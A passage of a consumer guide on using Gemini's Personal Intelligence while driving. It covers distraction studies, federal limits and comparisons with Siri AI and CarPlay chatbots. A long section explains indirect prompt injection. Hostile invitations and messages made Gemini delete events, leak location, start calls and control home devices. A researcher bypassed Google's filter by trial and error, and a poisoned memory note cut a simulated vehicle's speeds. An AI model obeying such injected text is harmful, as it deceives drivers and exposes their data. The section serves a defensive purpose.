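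Google paid for the study, helped conceive it and took part in the decision to publish, and two of the five authors worked there. Exponent, the consulting firm that ran the test, describes the software as a version of Gemini designed to encourage extended conversations, which if anything made the test harder for Google's product. Other choices made it easier. The route avoided highways and heavy traffic, the speed limit never exceeded 45 mph, and all the participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week. When a weak phone signal interrupted Gemini, an experimenter in the car reset it, whereas a driver alone would have to deal with the interruption or give up.

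The participants also used the researchers' phone, so they weren't asking about their own appointments and flights. No published study appears to have measured distraction from Personal Intelligence itself.

A simulator study by Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), *ChatGPT on the Road*, had more favorable results. Forty people drove with no assistant, with one that played scripted remarks, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. With the ChatGPT assistant, drivers kept a steadier lane position and varied their acceleration less than in the other two conditions, and they trusted it more than the scripted one. Steady driving is a good sign, but a driver can hold a lane well and still be slow to notice a child stepping off the curb. Drivers in a simulator also don't face the danger that makes people careful on real roads.

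Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, tested a conversational assistant on 28 people in another simulator. The assistant helped people take back control from a highly automated car, so the results provide little evidence about drivers who steer the whole time.

### How long the effect lasts

Monk and colleagues measured attention during each task, but not how quickly it recovered afterwards. The main evidence on recovery is a decade old and comes from experiments that psychologists at the University of Utah ran for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity linked to the motoring organization AAA. They rated mental workload on a scale from 1, for driving with no other task, to 5, for the same kind of sums-and-words test that Monk and colleagues later used.

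The largest of these, *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015), tested 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 in ten new car models. The drivers used each car's voice system to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio on a 2.7-mile loop of residential streets with a 25 mph limit. They pressed a switch whenever a small red light came on at the edge of their vision, and rated how demanding each drive had been. They then took the car home to practice for five days and came back for a second test.

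The ten systems averaged 3.34 on the scale and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. In the team's earlier work, a phone conversation scored about 2.3. Practice helped, but after the five days drivers still responded 42% more slowly when using the voice system than when only driving. The oldest age group responded 18% more slowly than the youngest when only driving, and 30% more slowly when using the system.

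The researchers had not expected what happened after a task ended. Drivers who had finished with the voice system, and were doing nothing but driving, remained slower than normal for up to 27 seconds. The researchers divided this period into three-second intervals and fitted a curve to the response times:

response time ≈ 806 × *n*^(−0.188) milliseconds

Here *n* is the interval number. The curve gives 806 milliseconds for the first three-second interval, about 595 for the fifth, which ends at 15 seconds, and about 533 for the ninth, which ends at 27 seconds. Roughly three-quarters of that recovery therefore happened within 15 seconds.

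At highway speed, 27 seconds is a long way. A car at 65 mph covers about 29.06 meters each second:

29.06 × 27 ≈ 785 meters

At 65 mph, a car travels almost half a mile (about 785 meters) in the 27 seconds that the impairment can last, though most of the impairment is near the beginning of that distance. The experiment did not test anyone at 65 mph. It was run at 25 mph, at which a car travels about 300 meters in the same time. The 27 seconds is also the worst case; Fortune (2015) reported that with the least distracting systems, the effect lasted a little over 15 seconds, or about 436 meters at 65 mph.

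It is unknown whether Gemini has a shorter after-effect. Strayer and colleagues found that workload was lower with systems that were intuitive, quick and reliable, and Gemini doesn't need the set phrases that made many of the 2015 systems frustrating. Their 2014 tests of Siri are a closer match to Personal Intelligence because drivers used it to review and change calendar appointments as well as to send messages. Siri scored above 4, and two drivers crashed in the simulator while using it. The team blamed Siri's unreliability. It gave different responses to nearly identical commands, and a driver who made a mistake in a message had to start again. An assistant that understands the driver the first time should do better, but it could still be unreliable if it presents the wrong email as the right one.

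### Why drivers who talk may not crash more

Studies of ordinary driving have mostly not found that hands-free calls cause crashes, which is surprising if conversation slows people's responses this much.

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars or trucks and record them for months. They then compare what drivers were doing just before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing at ordinary moments. The usual measure is an odds ratio:

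odds ratio = (crashes while talking ÷ crashes while not talking) ÷ (ordinary moments talking ÷ ordinary moments not talking)

Suppose drivers were talking in 100 of 1,000 ordinary moments and before 10 of 100 crashes. The ratio is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) = 1, so talking made no difference. If they had been talking before 20 of the crashes, the ratio would be 2.25.

Monk and colleagues review several such studies, including a 2013 one for the US government and a 2019 one on mainly cognitive tasks. Talking on a hands-free phone or with a passenger did not raise the risk of a crash or near-crash, but looking at a phone and handling it did. Gregory Fitch, who led the 2013 study, now works at Google and is one of Monk's co-authors, but other research groups reached similar results before Google had such a product to sell.

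Several things could explain why the experiments and the crash records disagree:

- **Drivers adapt.** They may slow down, leave a bigger gap or stop talking when the traffic gets difficult.
- **Drivers choose their moment.** Experimenters tell people when to start a task. On an ordinary trip, a driver can wait for a quiet stretch of road.
- **Most delays don't matter.** In the Gemini test, drivers took about a tenth of a second longer to respond to a vibration during a conversation than when following the map. At 65 mph that is three meters, which is rarely the difference between a crash and a safe stop.
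- **Talking can keep people alert.** Bond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a verbal task improved lane-keeping late in a drive of 80 to 90 minutes.
- **Crashes are rare.** In the invented example, 13 crashes while talking instead of 10 could easily be chance, so a study of that size would miss a modest increase in risk.

The first two explanations are encouraging only for drivers who adapt. Someone who keeps arguing with an assistant while merging onto a highway is closer to the people in the experiments, who had to carry on, than to the average driver in the crash studies. The crash studies are the better guide for a relaxed driver on an open road.

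They also concern conversations between people. Applying them to Gemini relies on the finding that talking to it takes about as much attention as a call. Nobody appears to have published crash data for drivers who use conversational AI.

### Short commands, long conversations and emails

In the Gemini test, a single question was no less demanding at any given moment than a long conversation, but it ended sooner. If Gemini's after-effect lasted as long as that of the worst 2015 system, a 35-second question would reduce a driver's attention for a total of 62 seconds, and a two-minute conversation for 147. Short requests are preferable because they distract the driver for less time, but that advantage disappears if the driver asks five in a row.

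Some long conversations with Gemini demand more of a driver than others. Kim proposed that drivers on the way to a wedding ask Gemini to be a tour guide for the city, then brainstorm gifts, then rehearse a speech. According to the research that Monk and colleagues review, speaking and listening both interfere with driving, but speaking interferes more. A driver mostly listens to a tour guide, while rehearsing a speech means composing sentences, remembering what comes next and judging how it sounded. Rehearsing is probably the most demanding of the three tasks, and it is also the easiest to do in a parked car.

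In the Utah team's 2014 research, people who only listened to messages read aloud had a workload of about 2, similar to a phone conversation. When they composed replies, it rose to about 3, even though the test system made no speech recognition errors. A computerized voice was no harder to follow than a human one, so a more natural voice for Gemini may be more pleasant but no safer.

Those test messages had no consequences for the listener. A real inbox may contain a medical result, a client's complaint or news of a layoff, and a driver will keep thinking about that after Gemini stops speaking. Emails also tend to be longer than anyone would choose to listen to. A driver who asks "What time does the clinic want me there?" hears only the useful part. The strongest argument for Personal Intelligence as a safety feature is that it can replace a minute of listening with one sentence, provided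 the sentence is correct.

### What official limits and ratings cover

The two-second limit comes from guidelines that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, issued in 2013. The voluntary guidelines cover tasks that drivers do by looking at and touching equipment built into the car. Each glance away from the road should last no more than two seconds, and the glances for one task should total no more than 12 seconds. A carmakers' association had earlier set the total at 20 seconds.

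By these measures, the single question to Gemini passed. The longer conversation averaged 10.1 seconds and passed the carmakers' test, but it failed NHTSA's 12-second test, which requires at least 85% of participants to stay under the limit. The total is a poor measure for anything that lasts several minutes, since drivers who only followed the map for five minutes averaged 16.5 seconds.

None of these limits covers the mental effort of talking. NHTSA planned guidelines in three phases, for built-in equipment, portable devices and voice systems. As of January 2026 it had not published the voice guidelines, according to Monk and colleagues. An assistant could therefore meet every federal limit on glances and still take up much of the driver's attention.

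NHTSA is preparing a simulator study that could help fill this gap. The study, described in a February notice (NHTSA, 2026), will involve 144 drivers and six voice systems, including Android Auto, Apple CarPlay and Google built-in. Each driver will do three tasks by voice and the same three on the touchscreen, plus one by voice only. One task is to navigate to a grocery store and add a stop for gas. Near the end, an obstacle will suddenly appear in the road while the driver is doing a task. The researchers will measure steering, speed, glances, pupil size, heart rate and responses to a vibrating device.

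Consumer Reports (2026), the US product-testing organization, supported the study but pointed out that the notice included no drive without a task. Without that comparison, NHTSA could learn whether voice is better than a touchscreen, but not how much worse it is than just driving. Consumer Reports also objected that drivers would use systems they already knew, under fairly favorable conditions, even though repeating or correcting a failed request may itself distract them. That objection applies to Gemini too, since drivers may have to question an answer that sounds wrong.

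NHTSA received four comments and then sent the plan for government approval, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*. The later notice mentions improvements to the study but doesn't list them. As of early December, the agency appears not to have published results or voice guidelines.

Car safety ratings don't settle the matter either, because a five-star car can have a distracting assistant. In 2026 Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, began to reward physical controls for basic functions such as turn signals and wipers. That may discourage carmakers from moving everything to a screen, but Euro NCAP doesn't appear to score how demanding a conversation with an assistant is. Google also doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in most of the countries Euro NCAP serves. The US government's ratings cover crash protection,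 rollover and crash-avoidance technology.

### Gemini compared with the alternatives

**Handling a phone** is the worst choice, and the evidence against it is the strongest. It takes the driver's eyes, a hand and attention at once, and studies of everyday driving have linked it to more crashes. In *Distracted driving*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, considers broad bans on manipulating electronic devices the most promising kind of phone law. A driver who would otherwise pick up the phone to look for an address is better off asking Gemini.

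**Pulling over** removes almost all of the distraction and lets the driver read the original email. It takes a few minutes and needs a suitable place. A highway shoulder isn't suitable, so a driver on a fast road may have to choose between asking Gemini now and waiting for the next exit.

**Doing without the answer** is the safest option when it can wait, as it often can. In Google's airport example, the driver doesn't need the gate number until after parking. The flight status might be useful during the drive, because learning of a delay could stop someone from speeding.

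People are likely to ask more questions when asking is easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a voice request carries a quarter of the risk of a phone search. A driver who replaces one phone search per trip with five voice requests then takes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 times the original risk. The feature makes driving safer for people who would otherwise have picked up the phone, but probably a little less safe for people who would have waited.

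### When to ask

1. **Before setting off**, ask anything that decides where to go or when to arrive. Get the address, confirm it and start the route. This is also the time to hear new messages and to ask about later stops, so that fewer questions come up on the way.
2. **In light traffic**, at a steady speed on a familiar or simple road, keep to requests with one short answer: when a pharmacy closes, how long the drive will take, where to stop for gas. Listening to general information is reasonable here too. On a long, dull stretch a conversation may help with alertness, but a sleepy driver needs to stop and rest.
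3. **Say nothing to Gemini** while merging, crossing a busy junction, looking for an exit, passing roadworks or driving in heavy rain. If a conversation is already under way, end it. Saying "stop" was enough in the Gemini test.
4. **Once parked**, do whatever involves composing, comparing or checking: replying to a client, choosing among several hotels, working out which of two bookings is current. Emails that could bring bad news also belong here.

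A red light is a less suitable time to talk to Gemini than it seems. Strayer and colleagues warn that a task's effects are likely to continue after the light turns green, and a driver rarely knows how many seconds are left. Older drivers have reason to be stricter at every stage, because the voice systems in the Utah tests slowed them much more than they slowed younger drivers.

Drivers should decide in advance how many times they will retry a failed request, because people tend to become absorbed in trying to make a machine understand them. In light traffic, it is reasonable to repeat the request once, more clearly. In other conditions, the driver should drop it after the first failure, without looking at the screen to see how Gemini transcribed it.

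## Protecting the assistant from deceptive messages

Anyone who knows a driver's email address can send them an email or a calendar invitation. If the driver has connected Workspace, Gemini may read the message while looking for an appointment or a flight, and the text then reaches the model together with the driver's question. Most unwanted email targets people and has no effect on an assistant, but a sender can also write a message aimed at the assistant.

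### How a message can work as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in an email, invitation or web page so that an assistant reading it takes it for an instruction. It is called "indirect" because the user never types the instruction.

Suppose a colleague invites a driver to lunch at a café on Mill Road and, as a joke, adds a line to the invitation's notes asking any AI assistant to say that lunch is on Park Road. When the driver asks where lunch is, Gemini should treat that line as part of the notes and answer "Mill Road". If it answers "Park Road", the injection has worked.

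This can happen because the model receives the question and the invitation as one piece of text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google's own AI laboratory, express the situation in a formula that amounts to this:

output = model(user's request + private data + attacker's text)

The attacker controls only the last part and usually can't see the private data. But current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable Gemini isn't necessarily safer.

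A message can mislead Gemini without a prompt injection. If someone enters a false address as the location of a meeting, Gemini can read the invitation correctly and still send the driver to the wrong place. A filter that looks for hidden instructions won't help, because the invitation contains none.

### The calendar-invitation study

In early 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested three products: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and a version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts, using invitations, emails and shared documents. An ordinary request, such as asking what was on the calendar that week, was enough to start an attack. The assistant then did things the user had not asked for:

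- It made offensive remarks and promoted an investment.
- It deleted calendar events.
- It opened windows, turned on lights and started a boiler in a home.
- It started a Zoom call that showed the user on video.
- It gave away the user's approximate location, the titles of meetings and the subject of an email.

Two of the study's 14 scenarios did not come from new experiments. The researchers argued that an attack could spread itself by email, and relied on someone else's earlier demonstration that an attacker could plant false information in Gemini's memory.

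The researchers rated the risks by adapting a car-industry cybersecurity standard that combines the harm an attack could do with how easily someone could carry it out. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, although their text puts ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) at those levels. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, because they ran it through both an invitation and an email. The likelihood scores were high because an attacker needed only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. The harm scores are the researchers' judgments. Their example of the worst level of physical harm is someone remotely hijacking a moving car, and none of the 14 scenarios reached that level.

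Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a full set of defenses would help. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, including the attacker's equipment, skill and knowledge of the system. With the defenses in place, the average was:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

A score from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", and no threat at that level rates above medium. A single extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the most harmful threats would be high risks again. The two zeros are based on the assumption that an attacker would have to know how Google built its defenses and spend months preparing.

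Google learned of the findings in February 2025. In a statement for the paper that June, it described the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had carried them out on products in public use. It had responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and improving its detection of injected instructions.

These experiments took place months before Gemini came to Android Auto and well over a year before Personal Intelligence did. They show that this type of attack works on Gemini-based assistants, but they don't measure how well the October 2026 release resists it.

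### Google's defenses

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several defenses for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app:

- Google trains the model on examples of attacks, so that it learns to ignore them.
- Separate models check emails and files for malicious instructions and filter out what they find.
- Google surrounds the retrieved text with reminders to do only what the user asked.
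- Gemini removes suspicious links and doesn't load images from outside addresses, since attackers can use both to extract data.
- For some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, Gemini asks the user to confirm.
- When a defense has blocked something, the user sees a notice with a link to a help page.

The last of these, the notice, suits someone at a desk better than a driver, who may be listening to the answer and never see it. Google also says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how many injections get through.

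*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps these defenses current. Its staff and outside researchers look for new attacks, and software generates variants of each one to retrain the filters and the model. Google can change some fixed rules more quickly than it can retrain, including those that limit which actions Gemini may take one after another. Gavish writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". He reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no success rates.

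### Why a defense can stop old attacks and miss new ones

Shi and colleagues published the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without special defenses and against Gemini 2.5 after Google had trained it on attacks. In most of their tests, the attacker tried to make Gemini pass on a passport number from earlier in the conversation.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 92% | 18% |
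| Adapted attack by email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Adapted attack by calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |
| The same calendar attack, with an added warning to the model | 10.8% | 6.2% |

The known attacks were messages the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0. For the adapted attacks, a program repeatedly rewrote its messages against the model being tested and kept the versions that came closest to succeeding. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

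Training teaches a model to recognize attacks like those in its training examples. An attacker can keep changing a message until it no longer resembles those examples, and needs only one version that works. Finding a very effective message against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused email functions but not calendar functions, which may partly explain why the calendar attack did so much better.

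The added warning told the model not to reveal private information. If an attacker sent the best calendar message to 1,000 people, and Gemini read it every time under the conditions of the test, the attack would succeed with about 946 people without the warning and about 62 with it. But such a warning could interfere with things a driver wants to do, such as sending a friend the address of a hotel.

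These rates are close to a worst case because the researchers assumed that Gemini would always retrieve the hostile message, and they tested the model without the other protections in Google's products. In a car, Gemini might never retrieve the message from the driver's inbox.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports much lower success rates from a public competition. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include participants' many failed attempts, while Shi and colleagues reported only the best message from each attack. Participants also had a harder task, because they had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. The concealment requirement fits driving well,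 since the final answer is usually all a driver hears.

### Weaknesses made public in 2026

In January, the security company Miggo described a way to use a calendar invitation to obtain private meeting data through Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attack created a new calendar event that leaked summaries of the victim's meetings. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the weakness had already been dealt with.

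In June 2026, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, one of the three researchers behind the invitation study, published the finding most relevant to driving. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* showed that messages from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS and similar apps could also carry injections, which took effect when a user asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out notifications.

Yair first tried the earlier way of triggering actions, and Gemini refused every time, so Google's fix had worked against the attack it was made for. Yair then figured out by trial and error how the new check probably worked, bypassed it, and reproduced nearly all of the earlier outcomes. This is evidence against the assumption that an attacker would need inside knowledge of the defenses, though Google may not have adopted all the defenses that Nassi and colleagues had in mind.

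Two of the outcomes were new. Gemini could announce a false message as though it came from one of the user's real contacts, even if the attacker didn't know any contact's name. It could also make lasting changes, such as saving a false name for the user or scheduling a task to read recent messages every evening. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a change made through the phone could affect their other devices.

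SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement on the first study. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved content filter now stopped them. Gemini began rolling out to Android Auto six days later, so Android Auto users probably never had the vulnerable version, although some may have used Gemini directly on their phones while driving.

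SafeBreach sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that such threats are serious. But its main criticism, that the same model receives both trusted requests and untrusted text, matches what Google's own researchers found. A better filter makes attacks harder, but the model still receives both.

### What could happen to a driver

SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* called the June finding especially concerning for hands-free use such as driving, when people rely heavily on voice. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of an injection harming a driver. Such cases could go unnoticed, because a driver who arrives at the wrong address would probably blame an ordinary mistake.

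**A false address** is the simplest attack, since an attacker may only need to put it in an invitation. It will usually waste the driver's time, but an attacker could also use it to lure the driver to a particular place. No published test appears to have changed a driver's destination this way.

The risk of a misleading spoken message is better supported, because Yair demonstrated one on Gemini's voice assistant. A driver who hears that their manager urgently needs a file, or that their child's school has called, may make a bad decision in traffic before checking whether the message is true.

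In **disclosure of private data**, the information goes to the attacker, rather than to passengers who overhear Gemini reading an email aloud. The attacker needs a way to get the information out, such as a link or a shared calendar event. The driver may hear nothing unusual.

A deceptive message could trick Gemini into making a phone or video call or, in cars with Google built-in, changing the climate or seat settings that Google lets it control. An attack that turned off the defroster in fog could be dangerous, but nobody appears to have demonstrated one, and the built-in assistant launched without access to Gmail.

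*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) illustrates the risk if an assistant had more control over a car. It describes a simulation in which researchers planted one false note about a minor fault in the memory of a vehicle that used Llama 3.1, a different model from Gemini. Across eight driving scenarios, the vehicle's target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The safety check accepted the new speeds because they were physically safe. Google's announcements don't describe Gemini as controlling a car's speed, steering or brakes.

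### Precautions

1. **Restrict automatic invitations.** Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The last option is the strictest. Limiting invitations to known senders still lets in a hostile colleague or former partner, and Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. With either setting, Gemini may still find the invitation in Gmail.
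2. **Refuse unexpected confirmations.** In Yair's tests, a user's casual "yes" could approve an action they knew nothing about. If Gemini asks about something the driver didn't request, or says something the driver doesn't understand, the safest response is to end the conversation.
3. **Check unfamiliar destinations before leaving.** Having Gemini read the address back catches many ordinary mistakes, but Gemini will just repeat a false address from the invitation. The driver should compare it with a source the sender doesn't control, such as the clinic's website.
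4. **Confirm surprising messages with the sender.** A driver who hears an urgent request for money, documents or a change of plan can stop and call the person on a number already saved in the phone. Calling a number from the message could reach the attacker.
5. **Disconnect apps that aren't needed.** Nassi and colleagues also recommend giving an assistant as few permissions as possible. Disconnecting Workspace closes the route through email and calendar, but Gemini on Android reads notifications through a separate feature called Utilities. Drivers who keep that feature can leave messages from strangers until they have parked.

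If Gemini does something strange, the driver should stop using it until the car is parked. Starting a new chat clears an injection that affected only the current conversation, but the driver also needs to delete the suspicious email or invitation so Gemini doesn't read it again. A new chat doesn't undo changes to Gemini's saved information or scheduled actions, so the driver can check both for entries they didn't create.

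## Comparing Gemini with other assistants in the car

iPhone owners can't use Android Auto, but since 11 November 2026 they have been able to talk to Gemini through CarPlay, Apple's software for showing iPhone apps on a car's screen. Daryanani (2026), in *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay*, announced the release for Google and suggested using it for brainstorming, catching up on an inbox and daily briefings. Gemini can discuss a driver's email on both systems, but on CarPlay it can do much less with what it finds.

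### What Gemini can do on CarPlay

Gemini can connect to Gmail and Google Calendar on CarPlay. It can summarize the day ahead, shorten a long email thread and talk through a reply, according to *Google brings the standalone Gemini app and Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay* (Oberoi, 2026). A driver can also ask when to leave for the next appointment. Conversations carry over from the iPhone to the car and back.

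On CarPlay, Gemini can't change the music, adjust the air conditioning or control other apps. "Take me to my doctor's appointment" is a single request on Android Auto, but it probably takes two steps on CarPlay. The driver has to get the address from Gemini, remember it and give it to a navigation app. The screen is unlikely to help, because Apple bars chatbots on CarPlay from showing text or images in their answers, as MacRumors' *Apple CarPlay Will Soon Get a Fourth AI Chatbot* (2026) explains. Apple wants to avoid distracting drivers, who can still read the conversation on their iPhones after parking.

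Google added Gemini to its Maps app for CarPlay in October, a month before the standalone Gemini app arrived. MacRumors' *Google Maps for CarPlay Getting Gemini AI* (2026) describes a feature called Ask Maps, which answers complicated questions about places and destinations. An iPhone owner may now have Gemini both in the standalone app, which can access their inbox, and in Maps, which has access to the route. Google doesn't appear to have announced a way to pass an address from the standalone app to Maps.

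The standalone app doesn't respond to "Hey Google". Dnistran reports in *Google's Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay* that the driver has to press its icon on the car's screen, which means taking a hand off the wheel and usually looking away from the road. After that, the conversation is hands-free, and the driver can interrupt an answer.

The icon appears only if users have the latest Gemini app on their iPhone, have allowed it to use the microphone, and have used Gemini Live on the phone at least once. Gemini can read their email only if they have also given it permission. Google is releasing the app worldwide in every language Gemini Live supports, and neither Oberoi nor Dnistran mentions an exception for Europe. Oberoi didn't have the app on the first day and expected the release to take a few days.

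Neither account mentions Google Photos or Personal Intelligence. Personal Intelligence works in the iPhone app, so it may also work in CarPlay, but the CarPlay app opens Gemini Live, which did not support the feature in March. Drivers can check whether it works by parking and asking Gemini about something that is only in their photos.

### Siri AI

The closest rival to Personal Intelligence is Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Siri. Apple (2026) introduced it in June and released it as a beta with iOS 27, the new iPhone software, on 14 September. It can search the user's messages, emails and photos. Vikhyat, in *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27*, also lists notes, reminders, calendar entries and files. Siri AI can also search other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, the iPhone's search system.

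In Apple's example for CarPlay, a driver asks which trailhead a friend suggested. The friend probably sent the name in a text message, and Google's list of connected apps for Personal Intelligence doesn't include text messages. Siri AI may therefore be more useful to people who make plans by text, though those whose plans arrive as booking emails may not notice a difference.

Siri can also operate more of the phone than Gemini can on CarPlay. Even before Siri AI, drivers could use Siri to play music, change the volume, call someone and navigate to a place in Maps, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to use handsfree voice control in CarPlay in iOS 26*. Notebookcheck reported in September that Siri is the only assistant on CarPlay that responds to a wake phrase. Drivers should therefore be able to find an address in an email and navigate to it without touching the screen, though Apple's trailhead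 example ends with Siri's answer and doesn't show whether one request can do both.

Siri AI's access to the car itself is limited. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that a July test version could read the remaining charge from some electric-car apps, though one of Lovejoy's colleagues could not get it to work with his own car. Even when it works, reading the charge does not let the driver control functions such as the heat.

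iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later model. Owners join a waiting list by opening Settings and tapping Siri, then "Try Siri AI (Beta)". Vikhyat writes that some people got access within minutes and others waited for days.

Siri AI started in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. Apple left iPhones in the European Union out of the initial release, and left China out altogether. The release did include the United Kingdom, so a driver in London with a recent iPhone can use Siri AI to search personal data across several apps. Google still doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in the UK.

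In June, John Velasco spent a week driving with an early version of Siri AI for *I just tried Siri AI in the iOS 27 CarPlay beta*, published by Tom's Guide. It took notes on a car he was reviewing, and a couple of minutes later added another point to the right note. It did worse when he asked why the New Jersey Turnpike was so slow, because it couldn't check live traffic. When he told it to search the news, it listed construction and road closures, but he learned at work that four trucks had crashed. He also couldn't interrupt it in the car, though he could on his phone.

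This was one person's experience with a developer version, and Apple may have fixed some of these problems before September. Christoffel (2026), in *CarPlay just got better, here’s everything new in iOS 27*, found the released version better than earlier ones at keeping track of a conversation, but didn't repeat the traffic test. No one appears to have published a comparison of how accurately Siri AI and Gemini answer the same questions from the same inbox in a car.

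### ChatGPT and other chatbots on CarPlay

Apple opened CarPlay to other companies' voice chatbots with iOS 26.4. ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity were available by May, and Anthropic's Claude followed in early September. Oberoi also lists Microsoft's Copilot.

These apps suit a driver who wants conversation on a long drive. According to Notebookcheck, Claude only answers by voice in the car and can't operate the vehicle's controls. ChatGPT is subject to the same Apple rules, so it probably has similar limits. It is less clear whether ChatGPT can use an email account in CarPlay that the driver has connected on the phone.

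A chatbot that isn't connected to a driver's inbox can't read their email, but the company that runs it still receives what the driver says. Someone who describes a medical appointment to ChatGPT, for example, has given OpenAI that information.

### The options side by side

| Assistant | Personal data it can use | Navigation and car controls | Phone or vehicle | Main permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
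| Gemini on Android Auto | Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Maps, YouTube, Search and past chats, where Personal Intelligence is available | Starts routes; controls music, calls and texts; no advertised climate control | Android phone and a compatible car | Microphone, location, and each group of connected apps |
| Gemini in cars with Google built-in | Incoming texts; Personal Intelligence promised | Starts routes; climate and seats in some models | A supported car; a paired phone for some features | Google sign-in on the car's display |
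| Gemini on CarPlay | Gmail, Calendar and recent chats | Can't control other apps or the car | iPhone with the latest Gemini app | Microphone and Google Workspace |
| Siri AI on CarPlay | Messages, Mail, Photos, Calendar, Notes and some other apps | Starts routes; controls music and calls; no advertised climate control | iPhone 15 Pro or later | Joining the beta, and access to personal data |
| ChatGPT on CarPlay | What the driver says; email access unconfirmed | Probably none | iPhone with iOS 26.4 or later | Probably the microphone |

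For most people, the choice of assistant depends mostly on the phone they already own. An Android owner can't choose Siri AI, and an iPhone owner can't get Gemini's Android Auto features by installing an app. Switching phones would make little sense for a feature used a few times a month to find something like a hotel address.

The biggest practical difference among the assistants that can read email is whether they can also set a route. On Android Auto, Gemini can turn an address from an email into a route, but on CarPlay the driver has to do that separately. This matters more than a small difference in how natural the conversation sounds, because the driver has to take the extra step while trying to get somewhere.

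Cars with Google built-in have the opposite strength. Android Authority explains that Gemini can control the heating in these cars because they run Android Automotive, a version of Android for the car's own computer. An app on a connected phone doesn't automatically get that access. Google warns drivers not to rely on Gemini for critical information or safety-related matters while driving, so anyone who asks it about an unfamiliar warning light should also check the printed manual or ask a mechanic.

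### Does it help that the data is already at Google?

Google says one advantage of Personal Intelligence is that a user's data "already lives at Google", so the user doesn't need to send it elsewhere. This is true of storage. A Gmail user who connects their inbox to another company's assistant gives that company at least some of their emails. The company then has its own copies, its own rules for keeping them and employees who might see them.

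An invented figure shows what the extra company could add. Suppose that any company holding a driver's email has a 1% chance each year of leaking it, independently of the others. With two companies, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

Keeping everything at Google avoids almost half of that risk. But the calculation doesn't account for how much data each leak would expose. An outside assistant that fetched ten emails could leak only those ten, while a leak at Google could include the whole inbox, the photos and the saved Gemini chats about both.

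Google's argument also leaves out the new uses of the driver's email. Google already stores it, searches it and filters it for spam. Connecting Gmail doesn't move the emails, but Gemini then also draws inferences from them and puts excerpts into chats that Google saves and may train on. If Google changes its policies, or someone gets into the account, that affects all of these uses at once.

Apple's design shows that an assistant can use personal data without its maker keeping a readable copy of each request. The search index for Siri AI stays on the device. When a request needs a more powerful model, the phone sends it to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers don't store the personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can check this. However, the Siri app saves conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so Siri's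 answer may be kept even if the servers don't store the request.

A driver who chooses Siri AI doesn't avoid Google altogether. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini models in training the new Siri, and Vikhyat writes that some Private Cloud Compute work runs on Google Cloud. Neither fact means that Google can read the requests. Training a model with Gemini's help doesn't send later users' emails to Google, and Apple's promise that nobody else can access the data also covers the cloud servers.

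Google's argument is a fair reason to prefer Gemini over an outside assistant that would need the same Gmail access, but a weak reason to connect Gmail at all. It also doesn't apply to data held elsewhere, such as an iPhone owner's text messages.

### Three drivers choosing an assistant

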